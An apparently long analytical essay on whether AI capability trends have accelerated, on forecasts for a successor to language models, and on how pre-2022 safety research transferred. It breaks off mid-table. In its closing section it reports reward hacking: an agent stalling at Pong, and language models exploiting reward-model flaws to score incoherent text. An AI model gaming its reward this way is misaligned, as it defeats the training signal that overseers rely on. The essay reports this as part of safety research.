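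The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, which is usually much shorter. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

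METR's formula is the same as Epoch's, with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty, but Epoch infers the difficulty from the AI scores, while METR takes it from human times. Neither formula includes release dates, so these indices, unlike Ho and colleagues' efficiency estimate, can show a step or a bend if the scores contain one.

### Two lines fit better than one

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write code without outside tools. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. One of the eight was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, each with its own height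 and slope.

Epoch judged the curves by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues had done for cost trends. It fitted each curve to the early data (up to June 2024 for ECI), forecast the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated. It compared the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months. The pair of lines forecast best on three of the four measures. On those three, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the test is stronger evidence for a speed-up than for two separate lines.

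WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line forecast its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to reward correct ones during training. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

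In a later analysis using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting models of the older kind. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. When OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line started 4.7 points above the other line. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate, far below AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

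Record-setting models differ in many ways besides reasoning. Pairs of models built on the same base come closer to isolating its effect:

| Ordinary version | ECI | Reasoning version | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 146.1 | 5.5 |
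| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025 | 136.2 | 1.0 |

The first three gains equal ten to twelve months of progress at the older rate, while Gemini's is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and that R1 took about 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>, including the pre-training it shares with V3. DeepSeek therefore gained about a year of progress with less than a fifth more computation. These pairs are good evidence for the jump, but they can't show whether reasoning models also improve faster from year to year.

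### A bend five months too early

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. The analysis covered models from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted a single line with one bend to all the record-setting models, reasoning or not. The best estimate for the date of the bend was 8 April 2024, when progress went from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so all of it falls before o1-preview's release.

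The fitting method could explain the early bend. Epoch required the two parts of the line to meet at the bend, so the line can't jump. If scores jump and then rise faster, a line without a gap can fit them only by turning upwards early. The two separate lines from September 2026 show how large this effect could be. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other one in early February 2024, seven months before there were any reasoning models to measure.

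But ordinary models seem to have sped up in 2024 as well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, their record rose by only 0.3 points. Over the next year, up to GPT-4.5, it rose by 11.1 points, almost as fast as the reasoning models' record. The average of 6 points a year combines a flat year with a fast one. The flat year may be partly due to an error in GPT-4's score, whose 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, but the second year's gain is large compared with the uncertainty in either of the scores used to calculate it.

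METR's results are consistent with this. In the data Epoch used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model from June 2024, had a horizon of 19 minutes, about twice GPT-4o's. The version released that October reached 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview, though the error ranges overlap widely. Epoch places the bend in METR's data in October 2024, with a smaller acceleration of about 40%.

Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is a label for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and long written reasoning. Developers could adopt some of these without the others. The pairs in the table are fairly direct evidence linking the jump to reasoning versions, but the steeper slope may have other causes, some of which may predate o1.

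### Capability as a product of S-curves

The faster pace might also be temporary. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, suggest that ordinary models were levelling off and that reasoning kept the overall trend going. They multiply S-curves together, because reasoning training needs a strong base model and amplifies what that model can do:

*h* = *g*<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + *g*<sub>2</sub> × reasoning)

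Here *h* is METR's time horizon, and *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are constants. "Base" and "reasoning" are S-curves that depend on the model's release date. For a model without reasoning training, the bracket equals 1.

They also prove a theorem about a simpler case, a product of *k* equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced turning points (where each curve reaches half its ceiling). Well before the first turning point, every curve grows exponentially, and the product's growth rate is *k* times that of a single curve. As each curve levels off, it stops contributing to growth, so the multiple falls from *k* to *k* − 1, then to *k* − 2, and so on. By the last turning point, the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling. After that, only a new S-curve, meaning another breakthrough, could keep exponential growth going.

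METR's horizons began growing faster in 2024, which the theorem does not describe. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate always falls, so the growth rate of the theorem's product can only fall too. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can speed up, because the bracket stays near 1 until reasoning begins to matter. The theorem therefore supports the fitted formula less than it first seems to.

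They fitted the formula to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The base curve's turning point came in November 2024, and the reasoning curve's would come in June 2026. They also fitted one plain S-curve to all the horizons together. Its turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

The plain curve failed almost at once. Its ceiling has to be twice its value at the turning point. METR's horizons were 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the fit, and METR's first estimate for it was 289 minutes. The error range was 109 to 1,225 minutes, too wide for this result alone to be decisive. But when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned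 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The two-curve version has not yet been properly tested, because it predicts much the same time horizons as METR's exponential until about July 2026, and METR's series ended in May.

Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the data they had fitted it to. The average squared error was 27 for the plain S-curve, 204 for the two-curve formula and 340 for METR's exponential. These errors are in squared minutes, so the newest models dominate the average. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, adds about 260 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% miss on GPT-4, at about 5 minutes, adds 0.3. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the two misses equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and offer their account as a plausible alternative to exponential growth rather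 than a forecast.

METR does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Wagenvoort's work on technology adoption suggests that these estimates would tend to be too low, as happened here.

Growth can slow without stopping. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. It expects this because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their whole budget only while that share is small.

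### What the units can make or hide

All these growth rates depend on the choice of units. Measured in minutes, the step from GPT-5 (137) to Claude Opus 4.5 (289) is larger than all the progress before GPT-5, though the two models came out less than four months apart. On a log scale, it is about one doubling, which is not unusual. ECI points are no more natural a unit, because their spacing comes from the assumption that scores on every test follow a logistic curve. A differently shaped curve could keep the models in the same order but change the gaps between them.

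ECI rises in a straight line while METR's horizon rises exponentially, mostly because they use different units. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with capability, and it gives a formula for converting one into the other. Applied to Epoch's two lines, the formula gives horizon growth of about 2.7-fold a year for ordinary models and ninefold for reasoning models, close to the threefold and tenfold growth in METR's own data. The formula was itself estimated from METR's horizons, so this match is not independent confirmation.

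Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and that it rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's formula assumes instead that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data, and on tasks left out of the fitting, their approach predicted success better than METR's assumption on all 12 measures they tried.

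A flat stretch in a scale can make steady progress look like a break in the trend. An AI whose ability rose steadily would pass very quickly through horizons of 2 to 30 minutes and then appear to slow down. The leading models passed through this range between GPT-4 (March 2023) and o1 (December 2024), the same period in which the trend seems to bend.

This problem mostly does not affect METR's published figures. Because METR assumes an even scale and uses each AI's results on all the tasks, its horizons follow Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability almost exactly, and more closely than they follow the corrected horizons. METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on these software tasks, even though "minutes" is a misleading label for part of it, and the speed-up is not just an artifact of the flat stretch.

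The choice of tasks also affects the estimated pace of progress. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less and were becoming too easy for the best models. After the change, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The estimated pace rose by about a quarter without any new models.

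ECI may have a more serious problem of this kind. People write new tests to tell the current models apart. If the tests written since 2024 favour the skills that reasoning training improves, ECI will rise faster than ability in general. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that its tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The steady line on WeirdML, a single test, could mean that the mix of tests caused ECI's acceleration, or only that reinforcement learning neglected the kind of problem WeirdML contains.

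Changing the scale can change the shape of a single trend line, but it can't merge two lines that overlap in time. From September 2024 to February 2025, developers were releasing both reasoning models and ordinary ones. In December, o1 scored 142.7. The best ordinary model on Epoch's list, GPT-4.5, came out two months later and scored 137.6. Any scale that keeps the models in the same order leaves o1 ahead. The jump is therefore a more robust finding than the claim that reasoning models improve more than twice as fast, because that ratio changes with the scale.

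### Telling a real change of pace from noise

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests a method for detecting accelerations on simulated data, in which the best models' true rate of improvement suddenly doubles. A program estimated each model's capability from simulated scores, fitted a line with one bend to the estimates, and flagged an acceleration if the slope had increased enough. With moderate noise, it detected the change after two to three months.

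Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the speed-up did. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, whereas a fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold one. The program detected the speed-up about 27% sooner when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

When the pace had not changed, the program still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If real accelerations were as likely as not and the program caught every one, about 72% of the accelerations it reported would be real. On the real scores, it estimated a 1.95-fold speed-up, just short of the twofold threshold, so it did not report an acceleration.

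To test the April 2024 bend, Epoch AI resampled its data 2,000 times. The bent line did better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the bent line's extra constants. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. These scores therefore probably did accelerate, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

### What kind of break it was

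The reasoning line showed no sign of levelling off through June 2026. It rose by about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at almost exactly the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which set a record of 162.5 on 9 June. No model in Epoch AI's 1 September data had beaten that score. Twelve weeks without a record is not unusual, since more than three months passed between o1 and the next record-setter. The line reaches 168.8 if extended to early December 2026, and the 90% range for the next record-setting model's score is 165 to 175.

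METR's series can't provide a similar check. A METR researcher calculates in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR's tasks had already reached their 16-hour limit in May. Nguyen and Fithian think the scale would be hard to extend beyond its longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. They also see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising evenly with human time on longer tasks.

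The 2024 break therefore combined a small jump, worth less than a year of earlier progress, with a faster pace that has lasted until at least mid-2026. Grace saw a similar combination in older technologies, though the jumps she recorded were far larger.

The evidence for premise 2, that AI's trend is an envelope like those of other technologies, is mixed. Successive methods did set the records, as on any envelope. But the premise also depends on the trend staying steady when the method changes, and in programming and mathematics it probably did not. Epoch's best description is two lines with different slopes, one for each kind of model. A single line through all the data would have hidden the change of method and made the forecasts too low. The bend is also an unreliable sign of new methods, because ordinary models were already improving faster before the first reasoning model appeared.

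## Whether the next method would bend the trend, and how much warning it would give

Reasoning models kept the transformer and added a stage of training. A method that replaced the transformer could change the trend more than reasoning models did, or not at all. Three writers have made detailed predictions that conflict. Scott Alexander expects progress to continue at the same rate. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, expects a sudden break with almost no warning. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thinks a new method might bend the trend but expects a more gradual change, over roughly six months to a few years, possibly up to a decade.

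### Alexander's case for an unbroken trend

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander responds to people who argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do, must be far off because language models can never reach it. Alexander grants their premise for the sake of argument but disputes their conclusion.

He first considers how different the successor would have to be. It would very likely be a neural network, since the brain is one, and it would probably use deep learning. Even well-known critics of language models do not reject deep learning. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning without language models, and Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. So the missing advance might be about as large as the transformer, or at most as large as deep learning itself.

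Alexander estimates the wait for the next major advance with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years, with a 25% chance of one within three. Deep learning in its modern form is sixteen years old, so he expects an advance as important as deep learning in sixteen more years, with a 25% chance of one within five.

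Finally, he thinks no leading company will risk a different method while language models still improve with more computation. If the models stopped improving, he expects there would be "a few months of confusion" while companies tried out proposals they already had. Progress would then resume where it had stopped, at the same rate.

### Where the nine years come from

If something has lasted *a* years, the version of Lindy's Law that Alexander uses puts the chance that it lasts at least *t* more at

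*a* / (*a* + *t*)

The chance that the wait ends within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *a*, so the median wait equals the age, and one quarter when *t* is *a*/3. If *a* is 9, the chance reaches one quarter after three years and three quarters after 27.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how such a formula can arise. Suppose new methods arrive at random at a fixed rate of *k* a year, and that nobody knows *k*, so every value from zero to some maximum *K* is equally likely. For a known *k*, the chance of no arrival in *t* years is e<sup>−*kt*</sup>. Averaging this over all the possible values of *k* gives

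(1 − e<sup>−*Kt*</sup>) / (*Kt*)

which soon becomes almost exactly 1/(*Kt*). Dividing the value at *a* + *t* years by the value at *a* years leaves *a*/(*a* + *t*). The true rate stays the same throughout this calculation, but a long wait is evidence that the rate is low.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date, and Alexander's own list of landmarks offers several:

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | Years until a 25% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Years until a 75% chance |
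|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 | 16 | 48 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 | 4 | 12 |
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 6 |

Each row is about an advance as large as the one in its first column, so the rows do not contradict one another. But people often recognise the size of an advance only years later. If someone published an advance as large as the transformer last year and nobody has noticed, the formula still puts half the probability after 2035, even though the advance has already happened.

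Lindy's Law also has two versions. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, describes it as the rule that a process will continue "on average" for about as long as it already has. In the formula above, however, the average wait is infinite and only the median equals the age. Ord shows that the two versions cannot both be true. If the average wait equals the age, the chance of lasting *t* more years is (*a*/(*a* + *t*))<sup>2</sup>. For the transformer, that gives a median of 3.7 more years and a 25% chance of lasting less than 1.4, both less than half of Alexander's figures.

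The squared formula also follows if the arrival rate rises in proportion to time, an assumption that may suit a growing field better than a fixed rate. Ord finds that the Lindy effect disappears if the rate rises exponentially. Alexander calls his estimate an upper bound because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will add to their efforts.

A more basic objection, from Caves (2008) in *Predicting future duration from present age*, is that the rule should be used only for things with no identifiable time scale. The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the same formula by assuming that we usually observe things at an ordinary moment in their lives. Alexander similarly argues that if a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be a remarkable coincidence to walk past in the hour before the next eruption. Caves shows that Gott's argument works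 only for an observer who doesn't know the age. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on earlier beliefs about how long such things last.

One of Gott's own forecasts shows the difference. In 1996, the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, and the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win. Caves points out that the chance would be 26% if each of the 30 clubs were equally likely to win each year.

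AI has a rough time scale too. Three of Alexander's landmarks came in the sixteen years after 2010. At that average rate, there is about a 43% chance of another within three years, though this counts advances smaller than the transformer. Alexander also says that growth in the number of researchers usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. If so, past intervals are a better guide than Lindy's Law to when the next advance will come. Although his 25% is not a measurement, it is a reasonable argument against ruling out a big change soon.

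### Would progress continue at the same rate?

This arithmetic does not show how fast AI would improve after the change. Alexander relies on the history of AI for that, but the latest change, to reasoning models, does not support him. On Epoch AI's measures of programming and mathematics, reasoning models have improved about two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. In the older technologies that Grace studied, sharp changes in the rate of progress also tended to come with jumps.

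Developers also adopted new methods while the old ones were still improving. Ordinary language models were improving quickly when OpenAI released o1, and researchers were still improving the LSTM when the transformer overtook it. A company may adopt a new method because it adds to the old one or beats it, without months of confusion beforehand.

There may also be no next method. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander describes the airspeed record as the work of three or four generations of engine. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough economic or political reason to build the next generation. AI companies have far stronger commercial reasons to continue, but his example shows that a trend built from successive methods can end with the latest one.

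### Byrnes's case for a sudden break

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that language models will never do some things that people can do, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He states this as a belief and does not argue for it there.

A rising trend would not refute Byrnes. In June 2026 he added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), regretting the word "plateau". He wrote that chess programs keep getting better but will never take over the world, and that language models might likewise improve indefinitely at some tasks while always failing at other, more important ones. A test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia would show a chess program stuck at 50%, while a test of chess alone would show steady progress. An index such as ECI could therefore reveal the limit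 Byrnes expects only if its tests include the missing abilities.

His main evidence that a better method exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He regards it as a nearly uniform learning system, built from about 100 million repeating units, that starts out random. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet it let people invent farming, computers and rockets, which our ancestors didn't need on the savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered.

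Byrnes also expects this method to need very little computation. He guesses, based on his views about what the brain calculates, that a single consumer graphics chip could train a system to human level and run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. That is less than the largest run in the 2025 experiments on the redesigned LSTM, and a small group could afford it. He notes that LSTMs and transformers already turn computation into performance at different rates, so present scaling curves may not apply to the next method.

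The most unusual part of his argument is that he thinks 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the method's first impressive result from superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Thirty person-years is two years' work for fifteen people. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

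Byrnes bases this on how the two kinds of system learn. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks imitation stops helping near the limit of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work out everything for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but little more to get it far past the best player. He sees no obstacle that would stop a brain-like system at human level but not earlier. He therefore expects such a system to go from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and he doesn't rule out this happening in a single training run.

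If such a method were possible, somebody might already have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly after years of being feasible, with exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also argues that an answer can be very hard to find even if it turns out to be simple, and gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. He expects language models to be no more than a useful tool in finding the next method, much like a search engine.

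Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them agree, when asked, that the methods might change, but they answer every other question about the future as if they won't. In 2023 he had already noticed people who gave a different method a probability of 50% or more and worked as if it were zero. He suggested, charitably, that they focused on the language-model scenario because it is more urgent and easier to work on, or, uncharitably, that some of them didn't really believe what they said they did.

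These are impressions rather than survey results. Greenblatt, for example, says most of his work assumes only that developers can train the AI and that progress is fairly gradual.

### Why the change might be slower

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, made the best-known case for gradual change in 2018. He argued that people usually build and use a worse version of a technology before they build a good one. Early AI systems could make up for poor methods with more computation, greater speed or many copies, so they would affect the world well before anyone built a system that matched people in every way.

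Greenblatt applied this reasoning to new methods in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects someone to have a weaker version of a method before anyone has the complete one, and developers may combine that version with language models. Its gains would then enter the existing trend gradually, though they might steepen it. He also expects the method to work first on very large computers. He thinks that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone with a far bigger cluster would train a system that could automate large parts of AI research.

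He doubts that a simple core would be quick to develop, because modern language models took many years of research even though a 30-page guide could explain much of how they work. Another commenter argued from evolution, which works by small steps that each have to be useful. If the brain's method depends on, say, twenty innovations, each should have helped by itself, and researchers who found only a few might get an AGI that was very expensive or no better than an unskilled person. A third replied that a modern steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place, even though its inventors improved the design gradually.

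Byrnes answered that he expects weaker versions of the new method, but that they will do nothing language models can't already do. He counts his 30 person-years only from the point when the new method surpasses language models at something important. He also doubts that combining the two methods would help. He thinks imitation would hold back a brain-like system, just as a person who automatically repeated whatever they heard would probably learn less well. In his view, developers already know about the brain's other useful parts, such as learning from reward, and use them where they help. He later looked into how language models had become more efficient and said he stood by the essay.

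Byrnes also asked what could hold a new method back for years after it had started to do impressive things. Greenblatt answered that the first version might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that it would take a while to close that gap.

The two also disagree about what Go shows. Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before DeepMind's AlphaGo, and his next method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that, by this analogy, the new method would need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people, which is very different from a small group succeeding with a few chips. Language models would also have already automated much human work by then.

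He estimates that each tenfold increase in computation raised AlphaZero by two to four standard deviations of human playing strength. At that rate, going from a skilled player to far beyond the best would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI systems near the level of top human experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same gain would take about 40,000 times as much.

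Training budgets have grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30-fold increase takes about two and a half years, a 300-fold increase about four, and a 40,000-fold increase seven or eight. These waits apply only if the new method needs the largest existing computers from the start. If it reached the level of a skilled person with a three-hundredth of the computing power a company already owned, the company could cover AlphaZero's whole distance in one training run. Greenblatt acknowledges that data centres built for language models might be available for this. The length of the warning may therefore depend more on how much computation the first useful version needs than on how brain-like the method is.

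In the same discussion, Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group builds powerful AI. He thought a sudden gain equal to at least two years of AI progress was more likely, with about a 10% chance before AI can fully automate AI research and 20% before superintelligence. A two-year jump would be too small to count as substantial by AI Impacts' definition, but it could still make safety work out of date. Greenblatt gave about a 65% chance that language models are the main route to automated AI research if AGI arrives before 2035, and said he could imagine figures between 30% and 90%.

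Others think even Greenblatt's pace is too fast. In *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum exchanges, a sceptic calls it extremely unlikely that researchers could get from the first idea for a new method to AGI within seven years.

Byrnes is right that smooth progress in language models cannot rule out a very different method. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years has much weaker support, because it depends on a guess about an algorithm nobody has found. Greenblatt's position fits the recent history of AI better, but all of that history comes from neural networks that needed more and more computation.

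### What warning there might be

People who only extend the capability trend cannot foresee a method that has not yet contributed to it. *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* connects this with Didier Sornette's work on "dragon-kings", extreme events produced by a different process from ordinary events. Fitting a curve to the ordinary events gives no warning of dragon-kings, but watching the process that produces them sometimes does. In AI, that means following methods that don't hold any records.

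Public scores gave little warning of the last two major changes of method. The transformer's first published results already beat the best translation systems, and the first reasoning models scored above the trend for ordinary models when OpenAI released them. In the worked example, method B climbs towards the frontier from below, but outsiders never saw either of these methods do that.

Some parts of the new methods were visible earlier, however. Language models could write out their steps before o1, and shogi programs used Stockfish's kind of network before Stockfish did. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that parts of a new method will appear in combination with older ones. The complete method spread quickly once it was public, and three rival companies released reasoning models within six months of o1.

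Regular tests of weaker methods would help, but they would also produce false alarms. Byrnes expects that shortly before superintelligence, the next method will look like probabilistic programming does today. Probabilistic programming is a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty. It has a few good results, some niche uses and enthusiastic supporters, but most AI researchers ignore it. Many methods fit this description and stay that way. Byrnes also expects the new systems to keep learning after their initial training, so one that failed a test might later learn to pass it.

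Scores at a single size can also mislead. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the budget *C* roughly as *C*<sup>0.39</sup>. Suppose a new method gains on today's transformers at the same rate, but needs twice as much computation as they do for the same result at 10<sup>20</sup> operations. A researcher who tested it only at that size would reject it. Yet it would match transformers at about six times that budget, and at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about the size of the largest training runs, it would be roughly a hundred times as efficient.

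Training each candidate at several sizes and comparing the slopes would reveal this pattern years before the method set a record, unless someone with a large computer tried it first. But the slopes have to hold over six orders of magnitude, and small errors in them grow large over that range. A method that works well in small runs can also be unstable in large ones. A steep slope is a good reason to run a larger test, but it doesn't show that the method will outperform the others.

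All of these signs depend on someone publishing the results. Alexander assumes that companies already have untried proposals, which the public may not know about. Byrnes thinks the path to AGI runs through small, openly published experiments, so the evidence would be public but mixed in with a great many similar papers.

But Byrnes also argues in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that researchers should stop publishing their most important ideas. He observes that AI companies publish far more than companies in almost any other industry, and he hopes secrecy would slow progress a little. He keeps some of his own views on the limits of language models private for the same reason. Secrecy would also give safety researchers less warning, so the extra time would be less useful to anyone outside the group with the new method.

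AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could shorten the warning further. They could try many neglected methods at several sizes, which researchers have had little time to do, and do much of the work of improving any that looked promising. Thirty person-years of research might then take weeks. The same systems could also help safety researchers screen published methods, but not methods that companies keep secret.

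### Candidate successors in late 2026

No successor had taken the lead on ECI by 1 September 2026.

Of the alternatives described so far, the redesigned LSTM has the best evidence, since it did better than dense transformers for the same computation. But its largest training run was about a thousandth the size of the largest runs for language models. The redesign is also a fairly small change, because the LSTM is still a neural network trained to predict text. Models that reason in internal numbers would be a bigger change for safety researchers, who would have less text to monitor.

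LeCun's and Marcus's proposals go further. Alexander's short descriptions of them rule out a system based on language models alone but leave most of the design open, so safety researchers can't use them to prepare in much detail.

The brain-like method is the furthest from a working system. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that there were dozens of conflicting theories of how the layers of the cortex work, and that the simulations based on them were toy models with no practical use. He thought the next method would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

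## What happened to earlier safety research when language models took over

In 2016 the best-known AI systems played games or labelled images, and much of the experimental work on AI safety used similar systems. By the end of 2022 the field had turned to language models. The survey *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) dates the shift to OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020. This shift is the closest thing to a natural experiment on premise 3, that safety results are tied to particular AI methods.

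Research can remain useful after the systems it began on are replaced. Later researchers may keep asking its question, reuse its technique or rely on its measured results, and people who trained on it may bring their skills to the new systems. Five lines of work from before 2022 show that some of these contributions can last better than others.

### Learning from human preferences

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues looked for a way to train AI on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. OpenAI gave a safety reason for the work in its announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, saying that getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour.

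In their method, a person watches two video clips of an AI's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the AI to earn a high predicted reward. If the reward model gives the clips total rewards of *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

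e<sup>*r*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*r*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*r*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred.

The method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 comparisons per task, although it had no access to the true reward. Results on seven Atari video games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The method beat ordinary training on a driving game but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added human demonstrations and got superhuman scores on two of nine games.

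OpenAI applied the technique to its language model GPT-2 in 2019. In early 2022, it used human comparisons of written answers to train InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained in a similar way, that November.

The technique carried over almost unchanged, because it needs only outputs that people can compare and a system that developers can train by reward. The measurements didn't carry over, since knowing that a simulated robot needs 700 comparisons doesn't help anyone estimate how many a chatbot needs.

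One qualitative finding did carry over to language models. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the AI sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) points out that language models also exploit flaws in their reward models. They can earn high predicted rewards for incoherent text.

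Researchers now also borrow methods from language models to train game-playing agents. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should train these agents the way they train language models.

### The problem list of 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed five research problems and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They wrote about reinforcement learning and supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) "for concreteness", but expected similar problems in other kinds of AI.

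| Problem | Example from 2016 | Form it takes for language models |
|---|---|---|
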